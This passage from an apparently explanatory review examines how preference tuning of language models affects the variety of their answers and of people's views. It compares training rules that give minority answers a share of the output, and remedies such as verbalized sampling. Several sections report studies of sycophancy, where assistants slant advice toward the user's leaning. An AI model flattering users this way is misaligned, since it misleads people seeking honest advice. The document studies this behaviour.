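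With the ordinary assistant, the gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of those the change was at least marginally significant. The gap widened by a marginally significant amount in only one task, a question about what people would pay for coffee. The change in the gap did not differ significantly between tasks with and without a correct answer, or between moral tasks and others.

Few researchers had expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push people apart. The experts had just been asked about sycophancy, which may have led them to exaggerate its importance.

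#### Why slanted advice can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the convergence mainly to information. In tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary assistant were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. Convergence was also greater when the assistant stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. It was not greater when people talked for longer, so extra time to think probably doesn't explain it. These are correlations, though, and the assistant may have raised more facts with people who were already open to changing their minds.

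Their explanation also requires people to correct for the slant. Suppose the best answer is 50, one person leans toward 30 and another toward 70, and the assistant shifts its advice by 10 toward each person's leaning, recommending 40 to the first and 60 to the second. If both know about the shift and correct for it, they arrive at 50. If they follow the advice as given, they end up at 40 and 60, which is still closer than where they began. But if the assistant shifts its advice by 20 and people expect a shift of only 10, it recommends 30 and 70, and they correct to 40 and 60. An assistant that is more sycophantic than people expect therefore produces less convergence, as in the experiment. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned to discount its agreement.

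#### What the result implies for approval training

The experiment compares finished assistants with no assistant, so it does not isolate the effect of approval training. Its evidence on sycophancy is still relevant, because preference tuning can make a model more sycophantic. To that extent, approval training would make people's decisions converge less, even if it makes their essays more alike.

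Users also rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the second difference was only marginally significant. Users seem to like some agreement, as Eder and colleagues found, but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found that all of them favoured the user's side, but that this tendency had not grown since 2024. Training on user approval may therefore not make assistants ever more sycophantic.

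### Informed and harmful convergence

When two people misread a tax table and an assistant explains it, their estimates should become more alike. Good advice is meant to produce this kind of convergence, and neither person loses a legitimate opinion, because they never disagreed about how much tax anyone ought to pay.

Sharing money with a stranger is different. In Conlon and Schwardmann's version, the experimenters doubled any money a person gave away, with a one-in-ten chance that it would be lost. Someone who had overlooked the doubling might give more after a conversation, which would be informed convergence. Someone else might give more only because the assistant's answers made generosity seem normal. That person has given up their own view for no reason they would accept, and if millions of people did the same, a real difference in values would disappear. The gap between average choices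 narrows by the same amount in both cases.

After a conversation, people in the experiment were more confident that they had made the best choice for themselves, even in tasks without a correct answer. This is weak evidence that the convergence was informed, because an assistant can increase people's confidence just by agreeing with them.

A better test would give one group a plain list of the facts the assistant usually mentions and let another group talk to the assistant. If both groups converged equally, the facts would explain the convergence. Researchers could also use two assistants with the same facts but different values. If each assistant's users moved toward its values, the assistants would be changing more than people's knowledge.

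Even when people converge because they are better informed, the group can end up less accurate. Suppose 100 people each estimate a quantity, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10. Because the errors partly cancel, the average of their estimates has an error of only about 1. If an assistant halves everyone's error to 5 but gives them all the same error, each person's estimate improves, but the error of the group's average rises to 5. This matters whenever a society relies on many separate judgements, as it does in markets and juries. Similarly, the chess players may each have chosen better openings while fewer people explored the alternatives.

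Conlon and Schwardmann's measure compares the averages of two groups, so it cannot show whether people's choices became more alike. The averages can move closer together while the choices within each group become more or less varied.

### Political beliefs

An assistant designed to promote a position can change what people think. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), which Padmakumar and He summarize, people wrote with a model that researchers had set to favour one side of an issue, such as whether social media is good or bad for society. The model influenced both the opinions in their texts and the opinions they held afterwards. However, the researchers introduced the model's slant deliberately, and it did not come from training on average approval.

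A shared slant can shift people's opinions without making them more alike. Suppose two people rate a policy at 20 and 80 out of 100. If an assistant moves both ratings up by 5, they remain 60 points apart. If it moves each rating a tenth of the way toward its own position of 70, they end up at 25 and 79, which is 54 points apart. Beliefs converge only if people who disagree with the assistant move further toward its position than those who already agree with it. Readers cannot distinguish the two patterns from a study that reports only the average change in opinion.

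Ordinary chatbots seem to have weaker effects on entrenched political views. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested conversations about four highly polarized issues and found that standard models had no effect on attitudes. Models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did shift them. The null result for standard models is important because those are the kind people actually use. But people have usually heard most of the arguments about such issues already, and they might be easier to influence on a question that is new to them.

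The style of an AI's answer also affects how much it changes people's beliefs. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most, while very confident ones led fewer people to switch sides. A surprising number of people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood it. If raters prefer detailed answers, training on their approval could make a model more persuasive, but Wu and colleagues compared answer styles, not training methods. In the opinion task, the AI was equally likely to support or oppose each person's view, so the experiment could not show what happens when everyone hears the same position.

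#### Discussion without agreement

AI help can improve political discussion without making people agree. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026), 711 people discussed controversial topics in small chat groups and could move between groups. When an AI suggested messages that took the other members' perspectives into account, people with different opinions became more likely to share a group. Suggestions based only on the user's own views had no such effect. In an earlier experiment that Huq and colleagues describe, AI rewording improved political conversations without systematically changing participants' policy positions.

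An assistant can also avoid supplying any arguments. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had some people talk to a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their views before they joined a three-person discussion. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who had watched an unrelated video. These participants also reported more empathy toward people who disagreed with them. Many people could use such a chatbot without all receiving the same opinion from it, though its questions might still draw their attention to the same points.

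### From one session to a whole society

Most of these experiments measured people during or soon after a single session, so it is unclear whether the effects would grow or fade with years of use. Huq and colleagues cite evidence that attempts to reduce political polarization often have short-lived effects, but Li and colleagues cite conversations with AI that durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Padmakumar and He caution that repeated use might change how people write, even though the text their participants wrote themselves stayed the same.

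People who never use a chatbot might still pick up its phrases by repeatedly reading text that others wrote with AI, and then add to the chatbot-like text that base models already learn from. Huq and colleagues cite studies in which exposure to AI influenced the language people later used with one another. However, shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared beliefs, since people with opposite views often use the same words.

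The large-scale evidence so far mostly concerns other kinds of AI. The chess study covers many people outside a laboratory, but they were playing a game with a clear objective. *AI and jobs* also cites an analysis of 67.9 million research papers as evidence that AI helps individual scientists while narrowing science as a whole. That analysis counts all AI methods, including traditional machine learning, and scientists who adopt AI may already work on different topics from those who don't. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) raises the possibility that knowledge and culture could narrow across society, but does not measure it.

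Researchers would have trouble detecting the effect of approval training on beliefs from surveys alone. If opinions became more alike after chatbots spread, news coverage or social media could be responsible, and comparing users with non-users would mix the effect of chatbots with existing differences between the two groups. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to differently tuned versions of one model for several months and test their unaided writing and opinions before and after. Companies could provide similar evidence by releasing a retrained assistant to randomly chosen users first.

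## Training objectives that leave minority answers a share

Standard preference tuning can stop a model from giving an answer because it scores slightly below the best one. Researchers have proposed several training objectives that would give such answers a share of the output, mostly using comparisons that developers already collect. The proposals define a fair share differently, so they can produce very different models from the same data.

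The earlier case with three answers, in which 55% of people rank A over B over C and 45% rank B over C over A, shows how much these objectives differ. The best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C, so a model that only maximizes reward always gives B. The calculations below assume perfect training and a reference model that gives each answer a third of the time.

### A separate weight for variety

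The KL penalty combines two quantities:

β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π, π_ref) − β · H(π)

H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π(y | x) over the model's answers, which is larger when the model spreads its output more widely. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y | x) over the same answers, which is larger when the model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. In Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, α, and maximize

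average of r(x, y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Setting α equal to β restores the standard objective. In general, the best model is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

When α is 1, this formula does not amplify people's preferences, and neither does standard tuning when β is 1. An 80/20 preference between two equally common answers therefore stays 80/20. This also holds for more than two answers if one score per answer explains everyone's choices.

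No set of scores does that for A, B and C. With α at 1, the model gives A 33% of the time, B 55% and C 12%, the same shares as standard tuning with β at 1. It gives C that often even though nobody ranks C first and everybody prefers B to it.

Preference matching, the method of Xiao and colleagues, drops the reference model and adds −log π(y | x) to the reward of each answer. On average, this equals an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. The logarithm makes π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)) at the best mix of answers. At that mix, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the gain per unit of probability added to y, r(y) − log π(y) − 1, must be equal for all answers. For two answers, the resulting shares match the Bradley–Terry formula. For A, B and C, they are again 33%, 55% and 12%.

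#### Why full proportionality is hard to reach

An entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading probability over any texts, including bad ones. Nearly all possible 200-token strings are gibberish, and they are so numerous that together they could receive much of the probability even if each has a low reward. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply their method only to responses that resemble natural language.

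Soft Preference Learning keeps the reference model but weakens its influence. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, the formula raises the reference probabilities to the power 0.1. Before the reward has any effect, an answer that the reference model gives a million times less often than another is only four times less likely. Excluding bad text then depends mostly on the reward model, which is least reliable on text unlike its training data.

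Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked best between the standard setting and α = 1, and that quality fell as α rose further. The sample stories in their paper come from a model with α set to twice β. With β at 0.1, that setting raises 80/20 odds to the fifth power, so the minority's answer appears in about one in a thousand responses. That is a thousand times more often than under standard tuning, but still far less than one in five. In the three-answer case, B would still make up 93% of the output. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that entropy bonuses also concentrate output when their weight is small.

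#### What the tests found

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, then collected 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with the usual way of getting more variety, raising the sampling temperature of a DPO model. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between quality and variety for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures. For six of those pairings, it also beat methods that exclude unlikely tokens during sampling.

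A likely reason is that temperature changes each token's probability separately, so one odd token can make the rest of the text incoherent. The weight α acts on the probability of a whole answer and keeps better answers more probable than worse ones. High values of α still lowered quality, but they rarely produced nonsense.

Variety also helped on difficult mathematics when the model could try many times. On the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10% with 128 attempts per problem, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works.

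Xiao and colleagues measured how far a tuned model's output was from its reward model's preferences. Their method reduced this distance from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The training therefore moves models in the intended direction, but this is weaker evidence that their output gets closer to people's preferences, because the training target is the reward model's estimate of those preferences, including its mistakes.

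### Equal shares for good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues take a different approach, in which every answer that is good enough should appear equally often. A developer chooses a threshold reward, and the method picks an "anchor" z, the answer above the threshold that the reference model gives most often. Every other answer y above the threshold gets a new reward:

r_new(y) = r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

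The added term is larger for rarer answers. In the formula for the best model, it exactly cancels the reference model's preference for common answers, so all the good answers end up equally likely. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

If the threshold is between the rewards of C and A, the model gives A and B half the time each and almost never gives C. It would do the same if the groups were 51% and 49% of the population, because the method ignores how far an answer exceeds the threshold. A threshold above A's reward leaves only B, and one below C's reward gives each answer a third. Because the threshold applies to the average score, an answer that matters only to a minority, such as information about the Pell Grant, could easily fall below it.

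The method largely fixed the random-number task, in which standard training had settled on only 1s or only 2s. Many runs now produced both about equally often. In the experiment with real user prompts, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. The results were mixed:

| Training | Distinct answers per prompt | Variety in meaning | Quality (separate reward model) |
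|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| Standard, first algorithm | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| Standard, second algorithm | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| Rescaled rewards, usual KL penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| Rescaled rewards, forward KL penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

Given the standard errors, only the last row suggests a real gain in distinct answers. Variety in meaning did not recover at all. In drug design, the method found 4–12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than a leading algorithm, but those molecules were no more varied in overall structure.

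#### Output in proportion to reward

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer, which raises the reward more for rare answers. Training settles when the divided rewards are equal for all answers, which happens when the model gives each answer in proportion to its original reward. If the original rewards were Borda scores, the model would give answers A, B and C in the 37/48/15 split described earlier.

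This works well when rewards have a meaningful zero, as with an automatic check of a program. Bradley–Terry rewards do not, because adding the same number to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The number added does change how often the model gives each answer. In the three-answer case, adding 1 would give A 39%, B 60% and C less than 1%, while adding 2 would give them 36%, 46% and 18%. A developer could therefore change C's share without any change in what people want.

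### Shares based on first choices

Another natural rule is to pick a person at random and give their favourite answer. Social choice theorists call this a random dictatorship. It gives A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time, and it never gives C.

Pairwise comparisons do not always reveal how many people rank each answer first. Suppose half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A. Every comparison then splits 50/50. The same would happen in a second population where half ranked B over A over C and the other half ranked C over A over B, even though nobody in the first population ranks B first and half of the second does.

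Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work around this with an upper limit. Anyone who ranks an answer first must prefer it to every rival. The share of people with that favourite therefore can't exceed u, the share who choose the answer over its strongest rival. Their rule gives each answer a probability of

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all answers)

For A, u is 0.55, because 55% prefer it to B and 55% prefer it to C. For B, it is 0.45, the share who prefer B to A. For C, it is 0, because nobody prefers C to B. The three values add up to 1, so the rule gives A 55%, B 45% and C 0%, without anyone having to state a first choice.

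In the 50/50 example, u is 0.5 for all three answers, so each gets a third of the output. The two real favourites each receive two thirds of their fair share, and the third answer, which nobody ranks first, receives as much as they do. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, the best guarantee any method based on pairwise comparisons can give every group is 2/M of its fair share, which is two thirds with three answers and a fifth with ten. The guarantee for a particular case can be much higher. Every group receives at least its fair share divided by the sum of u, and developers can calculate that sum from the comparisons.

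Unlike standard RLHF, the rule also limits how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group that makes up a fraction w of the population can never raise its favourite answer's share above (1 + w)/2.

However, reworded copies of an answer can increase its share. If the pool contains two versions of A that people like equally, each has a u of 0.5, because it ties with its copy. Together the two versions receive 69% of the output instead of 55%, and B's share falls to 31%. To prevent this, a developer would first have to group answers that express the same idea.

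#### Proportional shares and popularity

Kim and colleagues tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF and Nash learning recommended films that people preferred to a randomly chosen film about 77–78% of the time, but left at least one group without its favourite. The proportional rule's recommendations were preferred only 60% of the time, but every group's favourite received at least 49% of its fair share.

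Some loss of popularity is unavoidable, since a model that sometimes gives a minority's favourite answer will lose more comparisons judged by the majority. The rule has a setting that shifts output toward answers with a high u. At its extreme, the model always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. No rule can guarantee both that outcome and a share for every group.

The results with language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on invented preferences among ten colours. The worst-served group's favourite received 9% of its fair share, compared with almost nothing under DPO, but the win rate fell from 86% to 62%. In two tests that used comparisons by GPT-4.1, the worst-served group's figure rose from 13% to 14% when groups wanted different levels of expertise, and from 38% to 50% when they preferred different styles. Win rates in those two tests fell by only about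 one percentage point. None of these tests used human judgements, so it is unclear how well the rule would work on real disagreements.

### Majority rule by lottery

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to win comparisons against any other model:

find the π that maximizes the smallest value of P(π over π′), over all rival models π′

P(π over π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The solution is a maximal lottery, a mix of answers that no other mix can beat on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends this approach because it respects majorities and handles cycles sensibly. Maximal lotteries also have the lowest possible worst-case distortion, as discussed in an earlier section.

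The maximal lottery does not generally protect minorities. If answer A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, any model that sometimes gives B or C loses to one that always gives A. The lottery therefore always gives A, even though 45% of people rank it last. It mixes answers only when none of them beats all the others. In the earlier example of a cycle, where each answer loses to another by two to one, the model gives each answer a third of the time.

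In practice, developers would add a KL penalty to Nash learning, which can preserve a good deal of variety. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best model gives A 55% of the time, B 41% and C 4%. These shares resemble people's first choices only by coincidence, and at a weight of 0.01 the model gives A about 99% of the time. The penalty has more influence in Nash learning than in RLHF at the same weight, because a chance of winning cannot exceed 1, while Bradley–Terry rewards have no upper limit.

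Adding exact copies of an answer does not change the total share that a maximal lottery gives it. But Halpern and colleagues report that near-copies, which are common in language models' answers, can change the lottery no matter how close they are to the original.

### The worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. Suppose a first choice is worth 2 to each person, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. If the model gives B with probability b and A otherwise, the 55% group gets an average of 2 − b and the 45% group gets 2b. The smaller average is largest when the two are equal, which happens when the model gives B two thirds of the time and A one third. Each group then gets 1.33. Giving C some of the time would lower the smaller average.

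This calculation does not depend on the sizes of the groups, so the answer would be the same if the second group made up 1% of the population. This protects small minorities, but it also gives a tiny group as much influence as everyone else combined.

The rule also depends on comparing how much different people value answers. If every answer were worth twice as much to the second group (4, 2 and 0), the rule would give B only 40% of the time. The group would get its favourite less often because each response it likes would satisfy it more. Preference comparisons alone don't reveal how much each group values an answer, so a developer would have to assume a common scale.

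Developers also need to know who belongs to which group, and Kim and colleagues object that most such methods require group labels, which are rarely available. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) says that Chakraborty and colleagues address the lack of labels by learning a mixture of preference patterns. But as an earlier section explained, one anonymous comparison per person cannot show whether people disagree, let alone identify groups.

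### What each rule protects

The table shows what each rule would do in the three-answer case, and what each group's average score would be if its first, second and last choices are worth 2, 1 and 0.

| Rule | A | B | C | Value to the 55% | Value to the 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize reward, no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 |
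| First choices | 55% | 45% | 0% | 1.55 | 0.90 |
| Equal shares above a threshold | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Worst-off group | 33% | 67% | 0% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% | 1.20 | 1.23 |

A minority can be poorly served even when its favourite gets a share. Under first-choice sharing, the 45% see their favourite in proportion to their numbers but get only 0.90. Always giving B, the outcome that critics of RLHF complain about, gives both groups at least 1.00, because B is a tolerable second choice for the majority. First-choice sharing ignores second choices, so it suits cases in which people want to see their own view expressed, such as political questions, better than cases in which most people would accept a compromise.

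The maximal lottery protects the majority from losing to a compromise, and the worst-off rule protects whichever group would otherwise do badly. Soft Preference Learning happens to treat the two groups almost equally here. It gives C a share because it preserves the spread of the reward model's predictions, regardless of who benefits.

Other rules fall between these extremes. Halpern and colleagues discuss maximizing the product of everyone's utilities, which favours balance between groups but still accounts for their sizes. In this case, it would give A 10% of the time and B 90%.

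### Detecting disagreement

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, changes the reward model and leaves the training objective open. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible values in place of a single score. In the simpler version, each answer has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

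where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is 1 higher, people choose it 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. The model learns a large spread for answers whose results against others are less decisive than their average value would suggest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize a whole dataset by calculating the share of the variation in value that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from hidden context. In Anthropic's data, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgements alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness judgements alone and 0.53 for both together. The method therefore detected the conflict between the two standards without labels showing which standard each judgement used.

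This information does not by itself give minority answers a share, and the way Siththaranjan and colleagues used it would tend to reduce that share. They ranked each answer by a value near the bottom of its range, to avoid responses that some raters would consider very bad. On prompts designed to elicit harmful help, the reward model then preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, down from 25%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. That is a clear improvement in safety, but in the three-answer case the same method would rule out A, which 45% of people rank last, and favour the compromise. A developer who wanted to protect divisive answers could instead use the spread to decide which prompts need more than one answer.

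Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also point out that a separate range for each answer doesn't show whether the same users love both, which matters when a model makes several related choices. Suppose half of users love one answer and half love another. Giving both answers serves everyone if these are different people, but leaves half of users with nothing if they are the same people.

Their alternative learns a set of models without group labels. The algorithm starts with many candidates and goes through the comparisons in random order, keeping only the candidates that agree with each one and skipping any comparison that no remaining candidate agrees with. It repeats this with new random orders, so different runs favour different consistent sets of preferences. It then makes small random changes to the survivors and starts again. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if the comparisons contain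 no errors, each group's best model is among those this search aims to find. With real data, a candidate could survive because it agrees with someone's mistake.

### Errors and real disagreement

That problem affects every method that gives weight to minority judgements. If an 80/20 split comes from careless rating, a model that answers in proportion to the ratings would give users the worse answer one time in five.

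Slocum and colleagues attribute much of the 37% disagreement in Anthropic's data to noise, but we can't tell how much from that figure alone. (Xiao and colleagues say the 37% comes from the InstructGPT raters, who actually disagreed about 27% of the time.) If all comparisons are equally difficult, and everyone agrees on which answer is better but mistakenly picks the other one 24.5% of the time, two raters will disagree on 2 × 0.245 × 0.755, or 37%, of comparisons. They will disagree just as often if nobody makes mistakes and 24.5% of people firmly prefer the other answer. Producing answers in proportion to raters' choices would be harmful in the first case but reasonable in the second.

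Quality fell when Slocum and colleagues gave entropy a high weight. They suggest noise as one reason, since a high weight restores random errors that strong optimization would remove. The weaker influence of the reference model could also explain the drop. Researchers could test these explanations by training only on comparisons where nearly everyone in a large group of raters agrees. If quality still fell at high entropy, label errors would not be the main cause.

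Rater errors affect some sharing rules more than others. Suppose raters in the three-answer case make a random mistake in 10% of comparisons. A's lead over B and C shrinks to 54/46, and C now appears to beat B 10% of the time. The rule of Kim and colleagues would then give A 49%, B 42% and C 9%, and C's share would come entirely from these mistakes. The maximal lottery would still give A every time, because random errors shrink a majority but don't reverse it. Rules that don't take the size of a majority into account are less affected by random errors, but for the same reason they don't reflect real minorities.

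#### Repeated ratings

Asking people the same question twice, which can distinguish strong views from indifference, would also help to separate error from real disagreement. If all disagreement came from random error, people would contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, or 37% of the time. If it all came from firm preferences, they would never contradict themselves. Suppose they did so 20% of the time. That implies an error rate e of about 11%, because 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 is about 0.20. The real minority is then

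(observed minority share − e) / (1 − 2e)

which is about 17% instead of the observed 24.5%. A developer could use the corrected share as the target for proportional output. Repeated ratings cost more, but developers would need them only for a sample of comparisons, perhaps those where distributional preference learning shows a large spread. That method cannot do the job alone, since Siththaranjan and colleagues count both random error and differences in values as hidden context.

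Repeated ratings also can't separate every error from a real preference. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make errors look like firm preferences. A rater who believes a common medical myth will choose the answer that states it both times, so asking again won't reveal the error. Developers would still have to decide which questions have a right answer, and divide the model's output among competing answers only when a question doesn't have one.

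## Wider choices for raters and several answers for users

No rule for dividing a model's output, however fair, can give a share to an answer that raters never see. If every candidate answer expresses the same outlook, raters' choices cannot show how much support other outlooks have. Some remedies therefore keep the rule but widen the choice, either by showing raters more varied candidates or by giving users more than one answer.

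### Showing raters different answers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who ran the five-country survey, explain how the usual way of collecting preferences can hide disagreement. Developers draw several answers independently from a model and ask raters to pick one. In the researchers' example, someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want secular advice about grief. If all the answers are secular, religious raters pick the best secular one, and everyone appears to agree.

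As the survey showed, sets of four answers drawn this way seldom include a traditional one. If such answers were equally rare for every prompt, a developer would need sets of about 23 answers for 60% of the sets to include one, and that is too many for most raters to compare.

To remedy this, the researchers used negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. They did so with a single request for "four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes all four in one reply, so each can differ from the ones before it. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although the request named neither value.

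To see whether wider sets help training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contested topics, and compared three sources of candidates:

- independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B
- PRISM's original answers, drawn independently from 21 models
- negatively correlated answers from Llama 3.3 70B alone

A GPT-4o judge picked whichever answer better expressed a chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained two Llama models on those choices, using SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. When the answers were independent, whether they came from one model or 21, the trained models expressed the value better than the originals about half the time, close to chance. When one model was instructed to give negatively correlated answers, that share rose to roughly 70–90%.

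The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. That is acceptable for comparing the three sources, since its errors affected all of them. A bigger limitation is that each run simulated raters who all held the same value. The experiment shows that a model can learn a preference once some candidates express it, but not that it would still do so if trained on the average approval of raters who disagree. If most raters preferred the secular reply, strong optimization could still make the religious one very rare.

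Offering raters a wider range of answers is more useful when the data also show which rater chose which answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary Llama answer. The median rater made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can check whether people disagree.

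### Asking a finished model for several answers

Users can apply the same idea to a model that has already lost variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling to counter the effects of raters' preference for familiar text. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The user can also ask only for jokes with a probability below, say, 10%.

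Their explanation is that a tuned model gives the most typical response, which depends on the request. Asked for one joke, it gives a stock joke, but asked for five jokes with probabilities, it gives a spread of jokes that resembles what it learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this second way, its stated probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of training text, while direct requests kept producing states such as California and Texas.

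In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests. The researchers also tested it on poems at each stage of Tülu 3 70B's training, measuring variety by average embedding distance. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed around 30%. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's variety, while direct requests kept about a quarter.

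People noticed the difference too. For each kind of writing, 30 people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, but it doesn't help everywhere. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 50 answers, it covered 89.8% of the possibilities when asked simply for all of them and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. With the instructions in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, the figures were 68.1% and 68.6%, so the placement of the instructions made more difference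 than the probabilities did.

Plain lists and the standard form of verbalized sampling both lowered the scores that a judge model gave to the writing, though less for larger models. Variants that had the model reason first, or produce its answers over several turns, avoided this drop and raised quality in larger models. People rated only the variety of the texts, so their ratings don't show whether readers liked the texts more. Someone also has to choose among the five jokes. If everyone uses the first one, much of the variety may disappear again, unless the software picks one at random.

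#### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording a request is enough to make answers more varied, without asking for several answers. They had 15 models write metaphors about 12 topics in response to a plain request and five rewordings chosen in advance. One rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Another told it to work out what most models would write and then write something else.

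The poet wording more than tripled one measure of how many directions the embeddings spread over, from 13.8 to 44.8. The mix of ideas changed less. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to 34–35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this could easily be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify 39–45% of the reworded answers, compared with 20% of the plain ones. The unclassified answers might be unusually original or merely obscure, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test their quality.

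#### Showing users what is typical

Users might not ask for variety because they can't see that their answer is a common one. In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built a writing tool that generates 12 answers to a request and plots them on a map, highlighting the region where they cluster. Users can move new answers away from that region with a slider, which penalizes phrases that the 12 answers share and tokens to which a weaker model also assigns high probability.

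The tool raised a measure of variety in meaning by 85–167%. In a study with 16 people, 11 said they would use its strong setting for several kinds of task, compared with three for the ordinary output. The group was small and made up of regular AI users, but the result suggests that people don't always want the typical answer when they know they have a choice.

### Can prompting repair the loss?

Several researchers doubt that changes made after training are enough to fix the loss of diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras conclude in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that changes at the time of use cannot fix it alone. Fortier and colleagues make the weaker claim that it is difficult to mitigate after alignment. The Artificial Hivemind study also called for solutions at the training level.

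These studies offer little evidence on this point. Karouzos and colleagues tried switching off the model's written reasoning, but did not ask for varied answers. Fortier and colleagues did not test prompting remedies on tuned models, but they found that prompt wording affects what base models write. When they included nature-themed metaphors in the prompt as examples, the models' metaphors shifted toward images such as mist, seeds and fog. The Artificial Hivemind study relied on a sampling method called min-p, which barely reduced similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity from it, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

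The two sides are also measuring different things. Karouzos and colleagues asked a model the same plain question 16 times and measured how much its answers varied, which is the variety people get when they simply ask. Verbalized sampling changes the question. A model can tell everyone the same joke about coffee and still be able to write twenty others, so training can narrow a model's usual answers while leaving much of the variety available. Most people will never write a special prompt, but a company can build one into its product.

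The repair is partial, since Tülu's poems remained less varied than the base model's. Simpler adjustments, such as raising the sampling temperature, may do less. Verine and Le Bronnec found in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that a higher temperature often fails to widen the range of a model's answers unless the model was trained for coverage.

Common measures of variety may also exaggerate how well a remedy works. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined how stories open and how their emotional tone develops. Both became less varied even in a model trained to preserve diversity, and measures of wording and embeddings can miss this loss. A fair test would give a base model and its tuned version the same range of prompts, then count the different good ideas each produced.

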